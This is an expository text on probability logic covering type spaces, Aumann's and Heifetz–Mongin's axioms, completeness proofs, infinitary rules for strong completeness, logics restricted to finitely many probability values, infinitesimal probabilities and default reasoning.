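In many games, a player's best choice depends on what the other players believe, including what they believe about that player. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi modeled such situations with what game theorists now call a type space. It consists of a set of states and, for each agent and each state, a probability measure over that set. This measure is the agent's type at the state. Each state also determines the basic facts, such as the players' payoffs.

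Zhou gives an example in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, each toss a coin and see only their own result. Ann's coin is fair, Bob's is twice as likely to land heads as tails, and both players know this.

| State | Ann's coin | Bob's coin | Ann's measure | Bob's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 2/3 on state 1, 1/3 on state 2 | 1/2 on state 1, 1/2 on state 3 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2/3 on state 1, 1/3 on state 2 | 1/2 on state 2, 1/2 on state 4 |
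| 3 | tails | heads | 2/3 on state 3, 1/3 on state 4 | 1/2 on state 1, 1/2 on state 3 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 2/3 on state 3, 1/3 on state 4 | 1/2 on state 2, 1/2 on state 4 |

Let T be "both coins landed tails", and suppose the actual state is 1. Ann sees heads, so she is certain that T is false. But she does not know what Bob believes about T, because he gives it probability 0 if his coin landed heads and 1/2 if it landed tails. She gives probability 1/3 to his coin having landed tails, and so to "Bob gives T probability 1/2". Bob gives states 1 and 3 probability 1/2 each. Ann gives that statement probability 1/3 in both states, so Bob is certain that she does.

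Each state determines what the agents believe about the states, so a table with four rows is enough to work out their beliefs at any level, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks she thinks.

### The language of nested bounds

The language adds to propositional logic an operator for each agent and each fraction r from 0 to 1. Lᵃ_r φ means "Ann gives φ probability at least r", and Lᵇ_r φ means the same for Bob. Lᵃ_r φ is true at a state if Ann's probability measure there assigns at least r to the set of states where φ is true. Since φ may itself contain these operators, Ann's opinion about Bob can be written as Lᵃ_1/3 Lᵇ_1/2 T, which means that Ann gives probability at least 1/3 to Bob giving T probability at least 1/2. This formula is true at state 1.

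When only one agent matters, we drop the superscripts. As before, M_r φ ("at most r") is short for L_(1−r) ¬φ, ¬L_r φ means "less than r", and ¬M_r φ means "more than r".

In an infinite type space, some sets of states may have no probability. The definition of a type space therefore requires that whenever an event has a probability, so does the set of states where an agent gives that event probability at least r. Without this condition, Lᵃ_r Lᵇ_s φ might have no truth value.

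The modal logic of certainty is a special case. Heifetz and Mongin point out in *The Modal Logic of Probability* that their system reduces to the modal logic KD if 0 and 1 are the only bounds. KD is the system K plus the axiom that an agent is never certain of both φ and ¬φ.

### Aumann's axioms

Aumann proposed this language in his notes *Interactive Epistemology* (1995), together with a set of axioms. Heifetz and Mongin state the axioms in a slightly different form:

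1. L_0 φ
2. L_r ⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology
3. [L_r (φ ∧ ψ) ∧ L_s (φ ∧ ¬ψ)] → L_(r+s) φ, if r + s ≤ 1
4. [¬L_r (φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬L_s (φ ∧ ¬ψ)] → ¬L_(r+s) φ, if r + s ≤ 1
5. L_r φ → ¬L_s ¬φ, if r + s > 1

The system also includes propositional logic and a rule that if φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, so is L_r φ ↔ L_r ψ.

Axioms 3 and 4 express two ways in which bounds on exclusive events add up. Real probabilities obey six such principles, and Heifetz and Mongin checked which of them the system can prove:

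| Bound on one event | Bound on the other | Bound on their union | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least r | at least s | at least r + s | yes (axiom 3) |
| more than r | more than s | more than r + s | yes |
| at least r | more than s | more than r + s | yes |
| less than r | less than s | less than r + s | yes (axiom 4) |
| at most r | at most s | at most r + s | no |
| at most r | less than s | less than r + s | no |

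Their model with infinitely small values, mentioned earlier, shows that the last two are unprovable. In terms of the weather, its three states have these weights, where ε is infinitesimal:

| State | Weight |
|---|---|
| rain and cold | 1/3 + ε |
| no rain | 1/3 − ε |
| rain without cold | 1/3 + ε |

The weights add up to 1 + ε, but the axioms still hold. Axiom 2 holds because the total is at least 1. Axioms 3 and 4 hold because the weights of exclusive events add up. Axiom 5 could fail only if the weights of φ and ¬φ added up to at least some fraction greater than 1, and 1 + ε is smaller than every such fraction.

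The fifth principle in the table fails. "Rain and cold has probability at most 1/3" is short for "its negation has probability at least 2/3", which is true because the other two states weigh exactly 2/3 together. For the same reason, "rain without cold" has probability at most 1/3. If the principle held, rain would have probability at most 2/3, so "no rain" would have probability at least 1/3, but it weighs only 1/3 − ε.

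So Aumann's axioms cannot prove the principle, because everything they prove is true in models of this kind. Heifetz and Mongin used the same three weights to refute the sixth principle, which is equivalent to the fifth given the axioms. They left open whether adding the fifth principle alone would make the system complete.

### Two lists with the same total

Heifetz and Mongin instead added a more powerful rule, labelled (B). Like Scott's condition for comparisons, it applies to two lists of sentences, φ₁, …, φₘ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ, when the same number of sentences are true on each list at every state. The probabilities on the two lists then have the same sum, so lower bounds on the probabilities of all the φs and upper bounds for all but one of the ψs give a lower bound on the probability of the remaining ψ.

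In the formal rule, "equally many" means that for every k, at least k of the φs are true exactly when at least k of the ψs are. If the system proves this, we may infer

[L_r₁ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ L_rₘ φₘ ∧ M_s₂ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ M_sₙ ψₙ] → L_t ψ₁,

where t = (r₁ + … + rₘ) − (s₂ + … + sₙ) and t is between 0 and 1.

The missing principle about rain needs lists of only two sentences each:

| State | ¬(R ∧ C) | ¬(R ∧ ¬C) | ¬R | ⊤ |
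|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain and cold | false | true | false | true |
| no rain | true | true | true | true |
| rain without cold | true | false | false | true |

In each row, the number of true sentences among the first two equals the number among the last two. If the first two each have probability at least 2/3, and ⊤ has probability at most 1, then ¬R has probability at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. This conclusion failed in the three-state model. The model violates the rule because "⊤ has probability at most 1" abbreviates "¬⊤ has probability at least 0", which is true there even though ⊤ has weight 1 + ε.

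(B) has to be a rule about theorems. In their earlier abstract, Heifetz and Mongin wrote it as an axiom, a conditional whose antecedent says that the lists match. That axiom is not valid, because the lists can match at the actual state but not at others. If it is both rainy and cold, R ↔ C is true, so the one-sentence lists R and C match, but an agent may give rain probability 0.7 and cold 0.5. The 2001 rule applies only when it is a theorem that the lists match, and so only when they match at every state.

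(B) makes axioms 3 and 4 redundant. The complete system consists of axioms 1, 2 and 5, the rule for equivalent sentences, (B), and the axiom ¬L_r φ → M_r φ, which rules out a probability that is neither at least r nor at most r.

### The completeness proof

This system proves exactly the sentences that are true at every state of every type space. To prove completeness, the harder half, we take any consistent sentence θ and build a finite type space in which θ is true at some state.

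The sublanguage contains only sentences built from the basic sentences and agents that occur in θ, with nesting no deeper than in θ and bounds that are multiples of 1/q, where q is the smallest common denominator of the bounds in θ. Up to logical equivalence, there are finitely many such sentences.

As in the earlier filtrations, the states are the maximal consistent subsets of the sublanguage. For every set of states, some sentence belongs to exactly those states. If every state that contains φ also contains ψ, then φ → ψ is a theorem.

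Given a state Γ, an agent and a sentence φ, let α be the largest bound r for which Γ contains L_r φ, and β the smallest for which it contains M_r φ. If α = β, the agent's probability for φ must be exactly α. Otherwise it must lie strictly between α and β, and β is the next multiple of 1/q after α because, by ¬L_r φ → M_r φ, Γ contains M_r φ whenever it lacks L_r φ. If φ is already nested as deeply as θ, the sublanguage does not contain L_α φ, so Zhou first extends Γ to a sublanguage that allows one more level.

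For example, let q be 10, and suppose Γ fixes the probability of "rain and cold" at 0.4 and puts that of "rain without cold" strictly between 0.3 and 0.4. Since Γ is consistent, it must put the probability of rain strictly between 0.7 and 0.8. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.75 satisfy all three conditions.

Each interval contains a suitable number, but we need a single measure that satisfies all the intervals at once. Heifetz and Mongin used a theorem of the alternative by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. Here it implies that if there is no such measure, there are two lists of sentences, the φs and the ψs, with equally many true sentences at every state. Yet any numbers chosen from the intervals of the φs add up to more than any numbers chosen from the intervals of the ψs.

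Rule (B) excludes this. Suppose first that every interval on the lists is a single number, αᵢ for φᵢ and βⱼ for ψⱼ. Γ then contains "at least αᵢ" for each φᵢ and "at most βⱼ" for each ψⱼ. By (B), Γ also contains "at least (α₁ + … + αₘ) − (β₂ + … + βₙ)" for ψ₁. Since Γ fixes the probability of ψ₁ at β₁, this bound is at most β₁. So the αs add up to no more than the βs, which contradicts the choice of lists.

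If some of the intervals are open, let αᵢ be the lower end of each φᵢ's interval and βⱼ the upper end of each ψⱼ's. Γ then contains at least one strict bound, such as "more than α₁" for φ₁. By a strict version of the rule, which Heifetz and Mongin derive from (B), the αs add up to less than the βs. But if every choice from the first list's intervals exceeds every choice from the second's, the αs must add up to at least as much as the βs.

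**Truth.** With these measures, L_r φ is true at Γ exactly when Γ contains L_r φ. If Γ contains L_r φ, then r ≤ α, and the probability of φ is at least α. If not, then r is at least the next multiple of 1/q after α, and the probability of φ is less than that multiple. So θ is true at every state that contains it.

In the completeness proof for linear inequalities, the system's rules allowed adding the inequalities that led to a contradiction. The language here has no sums, but (B) has the same effect. Heifetz and Mongin add that an algorithm can construct the finite space, so the logic is decidable.

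### Agents who are certain of their own beliefs

The definition of a type space does not require agents to know what probabilities they assign. Suppose p is true at state 1 and false at state 2. At state 1 the agent gives the two states probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and at state 2 the agent gives them 0.4 and 0.6. At state 1, then, the agent gives p probability 0.5, but also gives probability 0.5 to being at state 2, where they give p probability 0.4.

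This would be odd for a belief, though not for the chances of a machine that moves at random between two states.

Two axioms, which are special cases of the uniformity axiom in Fagin and Halpern's logic, exclude such agents:

- L_r φ → L_1 L_r φ
- ¬L_r φ → L_1 ¬L_r φ

An agent who gives φ probability at least r is certain of doing so, and an agent who does not is certain of that. Requiring this only for r = 1, as logics of certainty do, does not guarantee it for other values of r. The agent in the example is certain of exactly the sentences that are true at both states, whichever state is actual, so they are never wrong or unsure about which sentences they are certain of. Their only uncertainty about their own beliefs concerns a probability between 0 and 1.

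A Harsanyi type space is a type space in which every agent, at every state, gives probability 1 to the states where that agent has the same type. The coin game is one, since Ann's measure at state 1 gives weight only to states 1 and 2, where her measure is the same. Heifetz and Mongin proved that their system with the two axioms is sound and complete for Harsanyi type spaces.

They only sketched the proof. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, gives it in full for a system with an infinitary rule in place of (B). The states are again maximal consistent subsets of a finite sublanguage. Zhou groups together states that contain the same sentences about the agent's beliefs, chooses one state to represent each group, and gives every other state in the group the same measure as the representative. This does not affect which sentences of the form L_r φ are true, because all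 states in a group contain the same sentences of that form.

We still have to check that the measure gives its own group probability 1. Let γ be the conjunction of the belief sentences, negated or not, that the group shares. By the two axioms, γ → L_1 γ is a theorem, so the measure gives probability 1 to the set of states that contain γ, which is exactly the group.

An agent who is certain about its own beliefs can still have false ones. The axiom L_1 φ → φ, under which anything the agent is certain of is true, fails in many type spaces. It can fail even when every state lies in the support of the agent's measure at that state, which is the smallest closed set with probability 1. Heifetz and Mongin report an example by Martin Meier. The states are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and φ is true everywhere except at the midpoint. The agent's measure at the midpoint is uniform, so its support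 is the whole line, and the agent is certain of φ there even though φ is false.

### One agent and several agents

For a single agent, the two axioms make nesting almost redundant. Zhou proves that if φ is built with connectives from sentences of the form L_s ψ, then φ ↔ L_r φ is a theorem for every r above 0. The agent is certain of φ if φ is true and certain of ¬φ if φ is false, so L_r φ is true exactly when φ is. For example, "the agent gives probability at least 0.3 to the claim that it gives rain probability at least 0.7" is equivalent to "the agent gives rain probability at least 0.7".

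Beliefs about another agent's beliefs do not collapse in this way. At state 1 of the coin game, for example, Lᵃ_1/3 Lᵇ_1/2 T is true but Lᵇ_1/2 T is false.

Zhou measures the difference by counting maximal consistent sets in a language with finitely many basic sentences and finitely many bounds. With one introspective agent, there are finitely many sets, because what the agent believes at one level determines everything at deeper levels. With two or more agents, there are as many sets as real numbers.

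The proof adapts an argument about knowledge by Sergiu Hart, Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet, who used the operator "knows whether φ". In Zhou's version, an agent "strongly believes whether φ" if they give φ or ¬φ a probability of at least some fixed bound. Sentences about whether Ann strongly believes whether p, whether Bob strongly believes whether she does, and so on can be combined into uncountably many consistent lists. The argument works only if the bound is above 1/2. Every agent gives a probability of at least 1/2 to φ or to ¬φ, so a bound of 1/2 or less would make all these sentences trivially true.

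Zhou also asks how an agent's probabilities relate to what the agent knows. The extended logic has a knowledge operator K that obeys the usual laws, and it includes Fagin and Halpern's axioms for consistency (here Kφ → L_1 φ) and state-determined probability (here L_r φ → K L_r φ and ¬L_r φ → K ¬L_r φ).

These axioms allow only one knowledge operator for given probabilities. Suppose K and K′ both obey them:

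1. Kφ → KKφ → L_1 Kφ, since the agent knows what they know and is certain of what they know.
2. L_1 Kφ → K′ L_1 Kφ, since K′ also covers the agent's own probabilities.
3. L_1 Kφ → Kφ, since if Kφ were false, the agent would know that, and so would be certain of ¬Kφ.
4. Kφ → K′Kφ → K′φ, from 1 to 3 and the laws of K′.

Exchanging K and K′ in the same argument gives the converse, so the two are equivalent. Yet Zhou proves that no sentence without K is equivalent to Kp. An agent's probabilities therefore determine what the agent knows, but the language of probabilities cannot express that knowledge.

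### Bounds or inequalities

Fagin and Halpern's language of knowledge and probability also allows nesting, and it can express much more because it has sums of probabilities. No single sentence built from bounds can express even "rain is more likely than cold". Suppose a sentence uses only bounds in tenths. One agent gives "rain only" probability 0.05, "cold only" 0.02 and "neither" 0.93, and another agent swaps the first two numbers. For both agents, the probability of each event is 0, strictly between 0 and 0.1, strictly between 0.9 and 1, or 1, and the swap never moves an event from one of these classes to another. The sentence is therefore true of both agents or of neither, although only the first agent thinks rain is more likely. Smaller numbers give the same result for finer bounds.

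Heifetz and Mongin see an advantage in the restriction. To accept w(R) − 2w(C) ≥ 0, an agent has to evaluate a combination of events, in effect the average payoff of a gamble that pays 1 if it rains and costs 2 if it is cold. In the simpler language, agents only judge how probable individual sentences are.

The two logics are complete for essentially the same models, provided that every sentence has a probability, so they prove the same sentences about bounds, which both languages can express. Fagin and Halpern's system puts the arithmetic in its axioms for inequalities, while Heifetz and Mongin's puts it in rule (B).

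### What the players know about the model

Game theorists usually start from a type space and reason about its states. Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology II*, asks what the players themselves know about the type space. The table for the coin game gives Bob's measure at every state. Ann seems to need that information to work out what Bob believes, but the model does not include how she gets it.

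Aumann builds the states out of sentences. A state is a list of sentences that contains all its own consequences and exactly one of f and ¬f for every sentence f. At a given state, Ann's probability for the set of states that contain f is the least upper bound of the numbers r for which that state contains "Ann gives f probability at least r". Aumann proved that these probabilities extend to a probability measure and that the resulting structure meets all the conditions on a model of knowledge and belief.

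In this construction, a state is a complete record of what is true, including what each player could truthfully assert about their own beliefs. A player only has to understand the language to know which beliefs go with which state. The construction also allows the players to disagree about the coins. Besides states like those in the table, it contains states where Ann is unsure how biased Bob's coin is, and states where Bob is wrong about what she thinks.

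The construction depends on which lists count as consistent. Aumann could define consistency by axioms and rules for knowledge alone, but he found no satisfactory rules for probability, and the axioms of 1995 do not appear in the published paper. He therefore called a list consistent if it has a model, and took a sentence to follow from a list if it is true in every model of the list. He denied that this is circular, saying that the purpose was to describe the states explicitly, not to do without models.

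Heifetz and Mongin's theorem supplies the missing rules for single sentences. Under these rules, a sentence that players might assert is consistent exactly when it is true at some state of some type space. But a state in Aumann's construction is an infinite list of sentences, and no finitary system can prove everything that follows from infinitely many sentences. Aumann knew of no application in economics or game theory that uses an inference from infinitely many premises. Still, finitary rules count as consistent some lists whose sentences are not all true together at any state of any type space. Meier's *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* uses infinitary rules to exclude these lists.

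## Ways to recover completeness for infinite sets of sentences

The 1/n set requires w(p) to be positive but at most 1/n for every n. Every finite subset has a model, but the whole set has none, so no sound system with finite proofs is strongly complete. Logicians have responded mainly by allowing proofs with infinitely many premises, limiting probabilities to finitely many values, or admitting infinitesimal probabilities.

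### A rule with infinitely many premises

A real number that is at least r − 1/k for every whole number k is at least r. The infinitary rule makes this fact a step of proof:

From γ → w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k for every k, infer γ → w(φ) ≥ r.

Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning*, trace the rule to papers that Ognjanović and Rašković published in 1999 and 2000, which used it to prove strong completeness. It refutes the 1/n set as follows:

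1. w(¬p) ≥ 1 − 1/n, for every n (premises, since w(p) ≤ 1/n is short for this)
2. w(¬p) ≥ 1 (from all the premises in 1, by the infinitary rule)
3. ¬(w(¬p) ≥ 1) (premise, since this is what w(p) > 0 means)
4. a contradiction (from 2 and 3)

Step 1 stands for infinitely many lines, so a proof can now continue after an infinite run of lines, as long as it has countably many lines.

The rule has to apply to premises as well as theorems. Zhou has a version for theorems only: if γ → w(φ) ≥ s is a theorem for every s below r, then so is γ → w(φ) ≥ r. This version cannot refute the 1/n set, because the members of that set are not theorems. Zhou also proved that a finitary rule can replace this version.

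### Lindenbaum's lemma with infinite proofs

The usual proof of Lindenbaum's lemma adds sentences one at a time and uses the finiteness of proofs to show that the union of the stages is consistent. This step fails with the new rule. If we start with w(p) > 0 and add w(p) ≤ 1, w(p) ≤ 1/2, w(p) ≤ 1/3 and so on, every stage has a model, but the union is the 1/n set.

*Dynamic Probability Logics* repairs the construction. At each stage, we add the next sentence on the list if the set built so far proves it, and otherwise we add its negation. If the rejected sentence has the form w(φ) ≥ r, we also add the negation of w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k for some k.

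We choose a k for which the stage does not prove w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k. Such a k exists, because otherwise the infinitary rule would let the stage prove w(φ) ≥ r, and we would not have rejected that bound. Adding the negations of both bounds keeps the stage consistent. If they led to a contradiction, the stage would prove that w(φ) ≥ r or w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k. Since the first bound implies the second, the stage would prove w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k, contrary to our choice of k.

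Suppose the starting set contains only w(p) > 0, and the first sentence on the list is w(¬p) ≥ 1. We reject this sentence and take k = 2, because the set does not prove w(¬p) ≥ 1/2. We then add ¬(w(¬p) ≥ 1/2), which means w(p) > 1/2. The construction will now reject w(p) ≤ 1/n for every n ≥ 2, so it cannot produce the 1/n set.

The finished set Δ is closed under the infinitary rule. If Δ lacks w(φ) ≥ r, it contains the negation of w(φ) ≥ r − 1/k for some k, so it cannot contain all the rule's premises. Every sentence provable from Δ, however long the proof, is therefore in Δ, and Δ contains no contradiction.

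This closure also fixes the canonical model. As before, μ(φ) is the least upper bound of the fractions r for which Δ contains w(φ) ≥ r. If μ(φ) ≥ r, then Δ contains w(φ) ≥ s for every fraction s < r, so by the rule it also contains w(φ) ≥ r. The truth lemma failed at this step for the 1/n set.

### Why nested beliefs need a stronger rule

Zhou showed that when beliefs can be about beliefs, a set of sentences can obey this rule and still have no model. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.69, of at least 0.699, of at least 0.6999 and so on, but is not certain that he gives it at least 0.7. The rule allows this because it applies to Ann's probabilities for a fixed sentence, whereas here her probability is always 1 and the sentence changes.

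If probabilities only had to add up over finitely many events, Ann could be certain of each sentence "Bob gives rain probability at least r" with r below 0.7, and also certain that he gives it less than 0.7. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered from 2, and Bob gives rain probability 0.7 − 1/n at state n. Ann gives every finite set of states probability 0 and the whole set probability 1. She is certain that Bob gives rain at least 0.69, because this is true at all but finitely many states, and the same holds for every other bound below 0.7. But there is no state where he gives rain at least 0.7. Countable additivity rules out Ann's measure, because the single states all have probability 0 and their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

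A strongly complete system for type spaces therefore needs a rule that captures countable additivity. Goldblatt (2008) states one directly in *Lindenbaum’s Lemma As An Axiom For Infinitary Logic*. If the sentences φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … together prove ψ, then the sentences L_r(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), for all n, together prove L_r ψ. In the example, the φs are the claims about Bob's probability with bounds below 0.7, and ψ is the claim with the bound 0.7. Ann is certain of every finite conjunction of the φs, so she must be certain of ψ.

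Goldblatt's rule has an instance for every infinite list of sentences that proves something. There are uncountably many such lists, so the stage construction, which has only countably many stages, can't deal with all of them. Goldblatt therefore made Lindenbaum's lemma a requirement on proof systems and showed that every system that meets it has a canonical model. It follows that a set of sentences semantically entails a sentence exactly when the least of these systems proves that sentence from the set.

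The requirement is not trivial, because the lemma can fail. In one of Goldblatt's examples, machines assign a whole number to every real number, and a set of sentences requires that no two real numbers get the same whole number. This set has no model, since there are more real numbers than whole numbers. But every countable subset has one, so a sound system whose proofs use only countably many premises cannot derive a contradiction from the full set.

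Kozen, Mardare and Panangaden, in *Strong Completeness for Markovian Logics*, removed the need to assume the lemma. They studied Markov processes, in which each state determines the probabilities of moving to other states, and which have the same structure as type spaces. Earlier completeness proofs for such logics, including those of Zhou and of Mardare and colleagues, had used rules like Goldblatt's and taken the lemma for granted. Kozen and colleagues replaced those rules with a nested form of the infinitary rule:

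From L_t₁ … L_tₖ L_r φ for every r below s, infer L_t₁ … L_tₖ L_s φ.

With one outer operator, L_1, this rule settles Ann's case. It has only countably many instances, because there are countably many sentences and countably many finite lists of fractions.

### The Rasiowa–Sikorski lemma

Kozen and colleagues obtain the states of their canonical model from a lemma that Helena Rasiowa and Roman Sikorski published in 1950. The lemma applies to any countable collection of infinitary inferences in which each conclusion is the weakest sentence that entails all the premises of that inference. Every consistent sentence then belongs to a maximal consistent set that contains the conclusion of each inference whenever it contains all the premises.

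We settle the inferences one by one. Given the sentences accepted so far, we ask whether we can consistently reject some premise of the next inference. If so, we reject that premise. If not, the accepted sentences entail every premise and therefore the conclusion, so we accept the conclusion. Either way, nothing we add later can violate this inference. The stage construction in *Dynamic Probability Logics* works in the same way, but it starts from a consistent set instead of a single sentence, as strong completeness requires.

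We still have to show that the probabilities at each state are countably additive. For this, it is enough that the probabilities of sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, … tend to 0 whenever each sentence is entailed by the next and no state contains all of them. For any ε > 0, we can give the countably many instances of the nested rule shares of ε that add up to ε, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8, …

1. The nested rule implies that the probability of an instance's conclusion is the limit of the probabilities of its premises. For each instance, choose a premise whose probability exceeds the conclusion's by no more than the instance's share.
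2. Consider any maximal set that contains every ψₙ and whose finite parts are all consistent. It is not a state, so it violates some instance. It therefore contains the chosen premise of that instance and the negation of its conclusion.
3. By compactness, which holds for sets whose finite parts are consistent, a single ψₙ and finitely many instances are enough. That ψₙ entails that, for at least one of these instances, the chosen premise is true and the conclusion false.
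4. By step 1, the probability of this is at most the sum of the shares, so the probability of ψₙ is at most ε.

This method uses countability twice, to find the states and to divide up ε. It also works when the probabilities at a state may add up to less than 1, and when the numbers are rates that can exceed 1. For rates, the logic needs one more infinitary rule, which derives a contradiction from the claims that a rate is at least r, for every r.

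### Change, intervention and definability

*Dynamic Probability Logics* adds an operator ○ for "at the next moment". A function f takes each state to its successor, and ○φ is true at a state if φ is true at its successor. In the canonical model, the successor of a state Δ contains φ whenever Δ contains ○φ. The successor must be closed under the nested rule too, so the rule has to allow any number of ○s in front of its premises and conclusion. With this change the system is strongly complete.

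The language can also express how beliefs relate to change. The axiom L_r ○φ ↔ ○L_r φ means that the probability an agent now gives to φ being true next equals the probability the agent will then give to φ. This axiom makes the extra ○s in the rule unnecessary.

*Strongly complete axiomatization for a logic with probabilistic interventionist counterfactuals* (Barbero and Virtema, 2023) applies infinitary rules to sentences about what would happen if someone fixed a variable's value. Suppose a table lists four equally weighted cases, in which X is 0, 1, 1 and 2. Two laws set Y to X + 1 and Z to X times Y, so Z is 0, 2, 2 and 6, and the probability that Z is 2 is 1/2. If someone sets Y to 1, the law for Y no longer applies but the law for Z does. Z becomes 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the probability that it is 2 falls to 1/4. Learning that Y is 1 would instead leave only the first case.

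Their language can express such claims, as well as conditional probabilities and comparisons. They considered aiming for weak completeness instead, but the method of Heifetz and Mongin does not seem to work when a language can express conditional probabilities. Their system has two infinitary rules, and the proof follows that of Rašković and colleagues.

To prove completeness, one starts from a class of models and looks for rules. One can also ask which classes of models a set of sentences can define, meaning that the sentences are valid in exactly the models in that class. *Goldblatt-Thomason Theorem for Probability Logic* (Chopoghloo, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard, 2026) answers this question for Markov processes by adapting a theorem from modal logic.

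Every definable class is closed under certain constructions, such as placing separate processes side by side as a single process, so some conditions are not definable. For example, no set of sentences defines the class of processes in which every state has the same probability measure, because placing two such processes with different measures side by side gives a process that violates the condition.

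Chopoghloo and colleagues prove that a class of processes closed under ultrafilter extensions is definable exactly when it meets the listed closure conditions. The usual proof relies on compactness, so they use the ultrafilter extension instead. This construction turns a process into a larger one whose states are maximal consistent collections of events that obey the nested infinitary rule. They apply the theorem to Harsanyi type spaces, in which agents are certain of their own beliefs.

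### Allowing only finitely many values

The 1/n set depends on arbitrarily small positive probabilities. *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents* (de Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek, 2007) rules these out by restricting probabilities to a fixed finite set F. F must contain 0 and 1, the sum of any two members if it is at most 1, and 1 minus any member. F therefore consists of the multiples of 1/N from 0 to 1 for some whole number N, such as the tenths. Sentences may still mention any fraction, even one outside F.

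Under the new axiom, if w(φ) is greater than one value in F, it is at least the next larger value. If F consists of the tenths from 0 to 1, w(p) > 0 implies w(p) ≥ 0.1, which contradicts w(p) ≤ 1/11. The 1/n set is therefore inconsistent, and refuting it takes only the two members w(p) > 0 and w(p) ≤ 1/11.

Compactness also holds in this logic. For every φ, it is a theorem that w(φ) is one of 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. A maximal consistent set must contain one of these eleven alternatives for each φ, so it gives every sentence an exact probability. At most ten mutually exclusive sentences can have positive probability. We can therefore keep splitting the possibilities until no part can be divided into two parts with positive probability, then represent each part that has positive probability by a single world of the same weight.

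If F contains only 0 and 1, the logic reduces to an ordinary modal logic of certainty. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues suggest choosing F to suit the application, for example, using nine values for a verbal scale from "impossible" through "small chance" and "most likely" to "certain".

The restriction imposes constraints that ordinary probability does not. With steps of 0.1, an agent who gives rain a probability above 0.7 must give it at least 0.8. Independence also becomes hard to represent. In an example from the same paper, a robot must defuse a bomb that is equally likely to be in either of two packages, and it can do so only by dunking the right package in a toilet. Each dunking clogs the toilet with probability 0.1. The robot wants the bomb defused and the toilet clear with probability at least 0.8, and the program that implements the logic finds that it must dunk both packages.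 The problem description sets the probability that the toilet stays clear after two dunkings at 0.8. Independent dunkings would give 0.81, which is not a multiple of 0.1. Smaller steps help but do not remove the difficulty. With steps of 1/1000, an agent can consider three tosses of a fair coin independent but not four, since 1/16 is not a multiple of 1/1000.

Strong completeness is possible with an infinite set of values if the language can express less. *Strong Completeness of Coalgebraic Modal Logics* (2009) considers sentences of the form "φ has measure exactly m", where m comes from a countable set such as the whole numbers. It lets some events have no measure, which keeps the logic compact. If every event had a measure, the sentences "φ does not have measure 0", "φ does not have measure 1" and so on would form another set that has no model even though each of its finite subsets has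 one.

### Why limiting the numbers in sentences is not enough

Another restriction limits which fractions can appear in sentences but lets probabilities take any real value. The 1/n set then can't be expressed, but Zhou used a system of linear conditions on probabilities over trees to prove that strong completeness still fails.

Cleo's dart provides a simpler example that needs only the bounds 1/2 and 1. Cleo thinks that the dart might hit the midpoint of the line, so she does not give "it misses the midpoint" probability 1. She considers infinitely many other points, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is certain that the dart will hit at most one of them. For each point n she also has in mind a region of the line that does not contain the midpoint, and she holds two opinions:

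- "The midpoint or region n" has probability at most 1/2.
- "Point n or region n" has probability at least 1/2.

The region's probability plus the midpoint's is at most 1/2, and the region's probability plus point n's is at least 1/2, so point n is at least as likely as the midpoint. Infinitely many exclusive events can't all have at least the same positive real probability, so Cleo's opinions have no model. Any finite set of them has one. For the first N points, we can use 2N + 2 equally likely places and let each region consist of N places other than the midpoint and point n. Both sums are then exactly 1/2.

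Sentences that mention only 1/2 can thus compare events with arbitrarily small probabilities, so Zhou attributes the failure to explicit probabilities in the language and not to how many fractions are available. Limiting the values that probabilities can take blocks the example. If every probability must be a multiple of 0.1, the midpoint has probability at least 0.1, so eleven exclusive points would have a total probability of at least 1.1. This contradiction follows from only finitely many of Cleo's opinions.

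### Infinitesimal probabilities

If p has an infinitesimal probability ε, positive but smaller than every 1/n, every sentence in the 1/n set is true. The infinitary rule is then unsound, because the probability of ¬p is 1 − ε, which is at least 1 − 1/k for every k but is not 1.

If the language mentions only rational numbers, and each model may have its own infinitesimal probabilities, then every consequence of an infinite set of sentences has a finite proof from that set, because first-order logic is compact. The system of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo is strongly complete for these models without any change to its rules, though it is only weakly complete for real-valued probabilities. Its axioms remain sound because the laws of linear inequalities also hold for infinitesimals.

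Rašković and colleagues wanted a language that could also mention infinitesimals. They fixed the range of probabilities in advance as the numbers from 0 to 1 obtained from an infinitesimal ε and the rational numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Compactness fails again for this range. Each finite part of the set requiring w(p) to be positive but smaller than all of ε, ε², ε³, … has a model. The whole set has none, because every positive number in the range is larger than some power of ε.

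Their system therefore needs infinitary rules. One of them derives a contradiction from the claims that w(p) differs from s, taken for every value s in the range. Here w(p) cannot be 0, because it is positive. It also cannot equal any positive s, because some power of ε is smaller than s and w(p) is smaller than that power, so the rule refutes the set. With three such rules, the system is strongly complete.

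### Rules with exceptions

Rašković and colleagues used infinitesimals to formalise defaults, which are rules with exceptions such as "birds generally fly". They read "if A, then generally C" to mean that the probability of C given A is infinitely close to 1, and treat the default as true if A has probability 0. Infinitesimals let them use a single probability function, where Adams had needed a sequence of them to express that premises can be as close to certain as one likes.

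For finitely many defaults, the consequences are again exactly those of system P. The proof that system P derives all of them reuses the layers from Adams's logic and gives each layer an infinitesimal fraction of the previous layer's weight.

The match with system P extends to infinitely many defaults if they contain only finitely many basic sentences, but not to all infinite sets. It fails for the earlier example, which contains the defaults "if pₙ, then generally pₙ₊₁" and "if pₙ₊₁, then generally not pₙ" for every n. These defaults make pₙ infinitely less probable than pₙ₊₁. In the range that Rašković and colleagues chose, every infinitesimal is at most an ordinary multiple of ε. The probability of p₀ is therefore at most an ordinary multiple of εⁿ for every n, so it is 0. Their system then derives "if p₀, then generally a contradiction", which system P does not derive.

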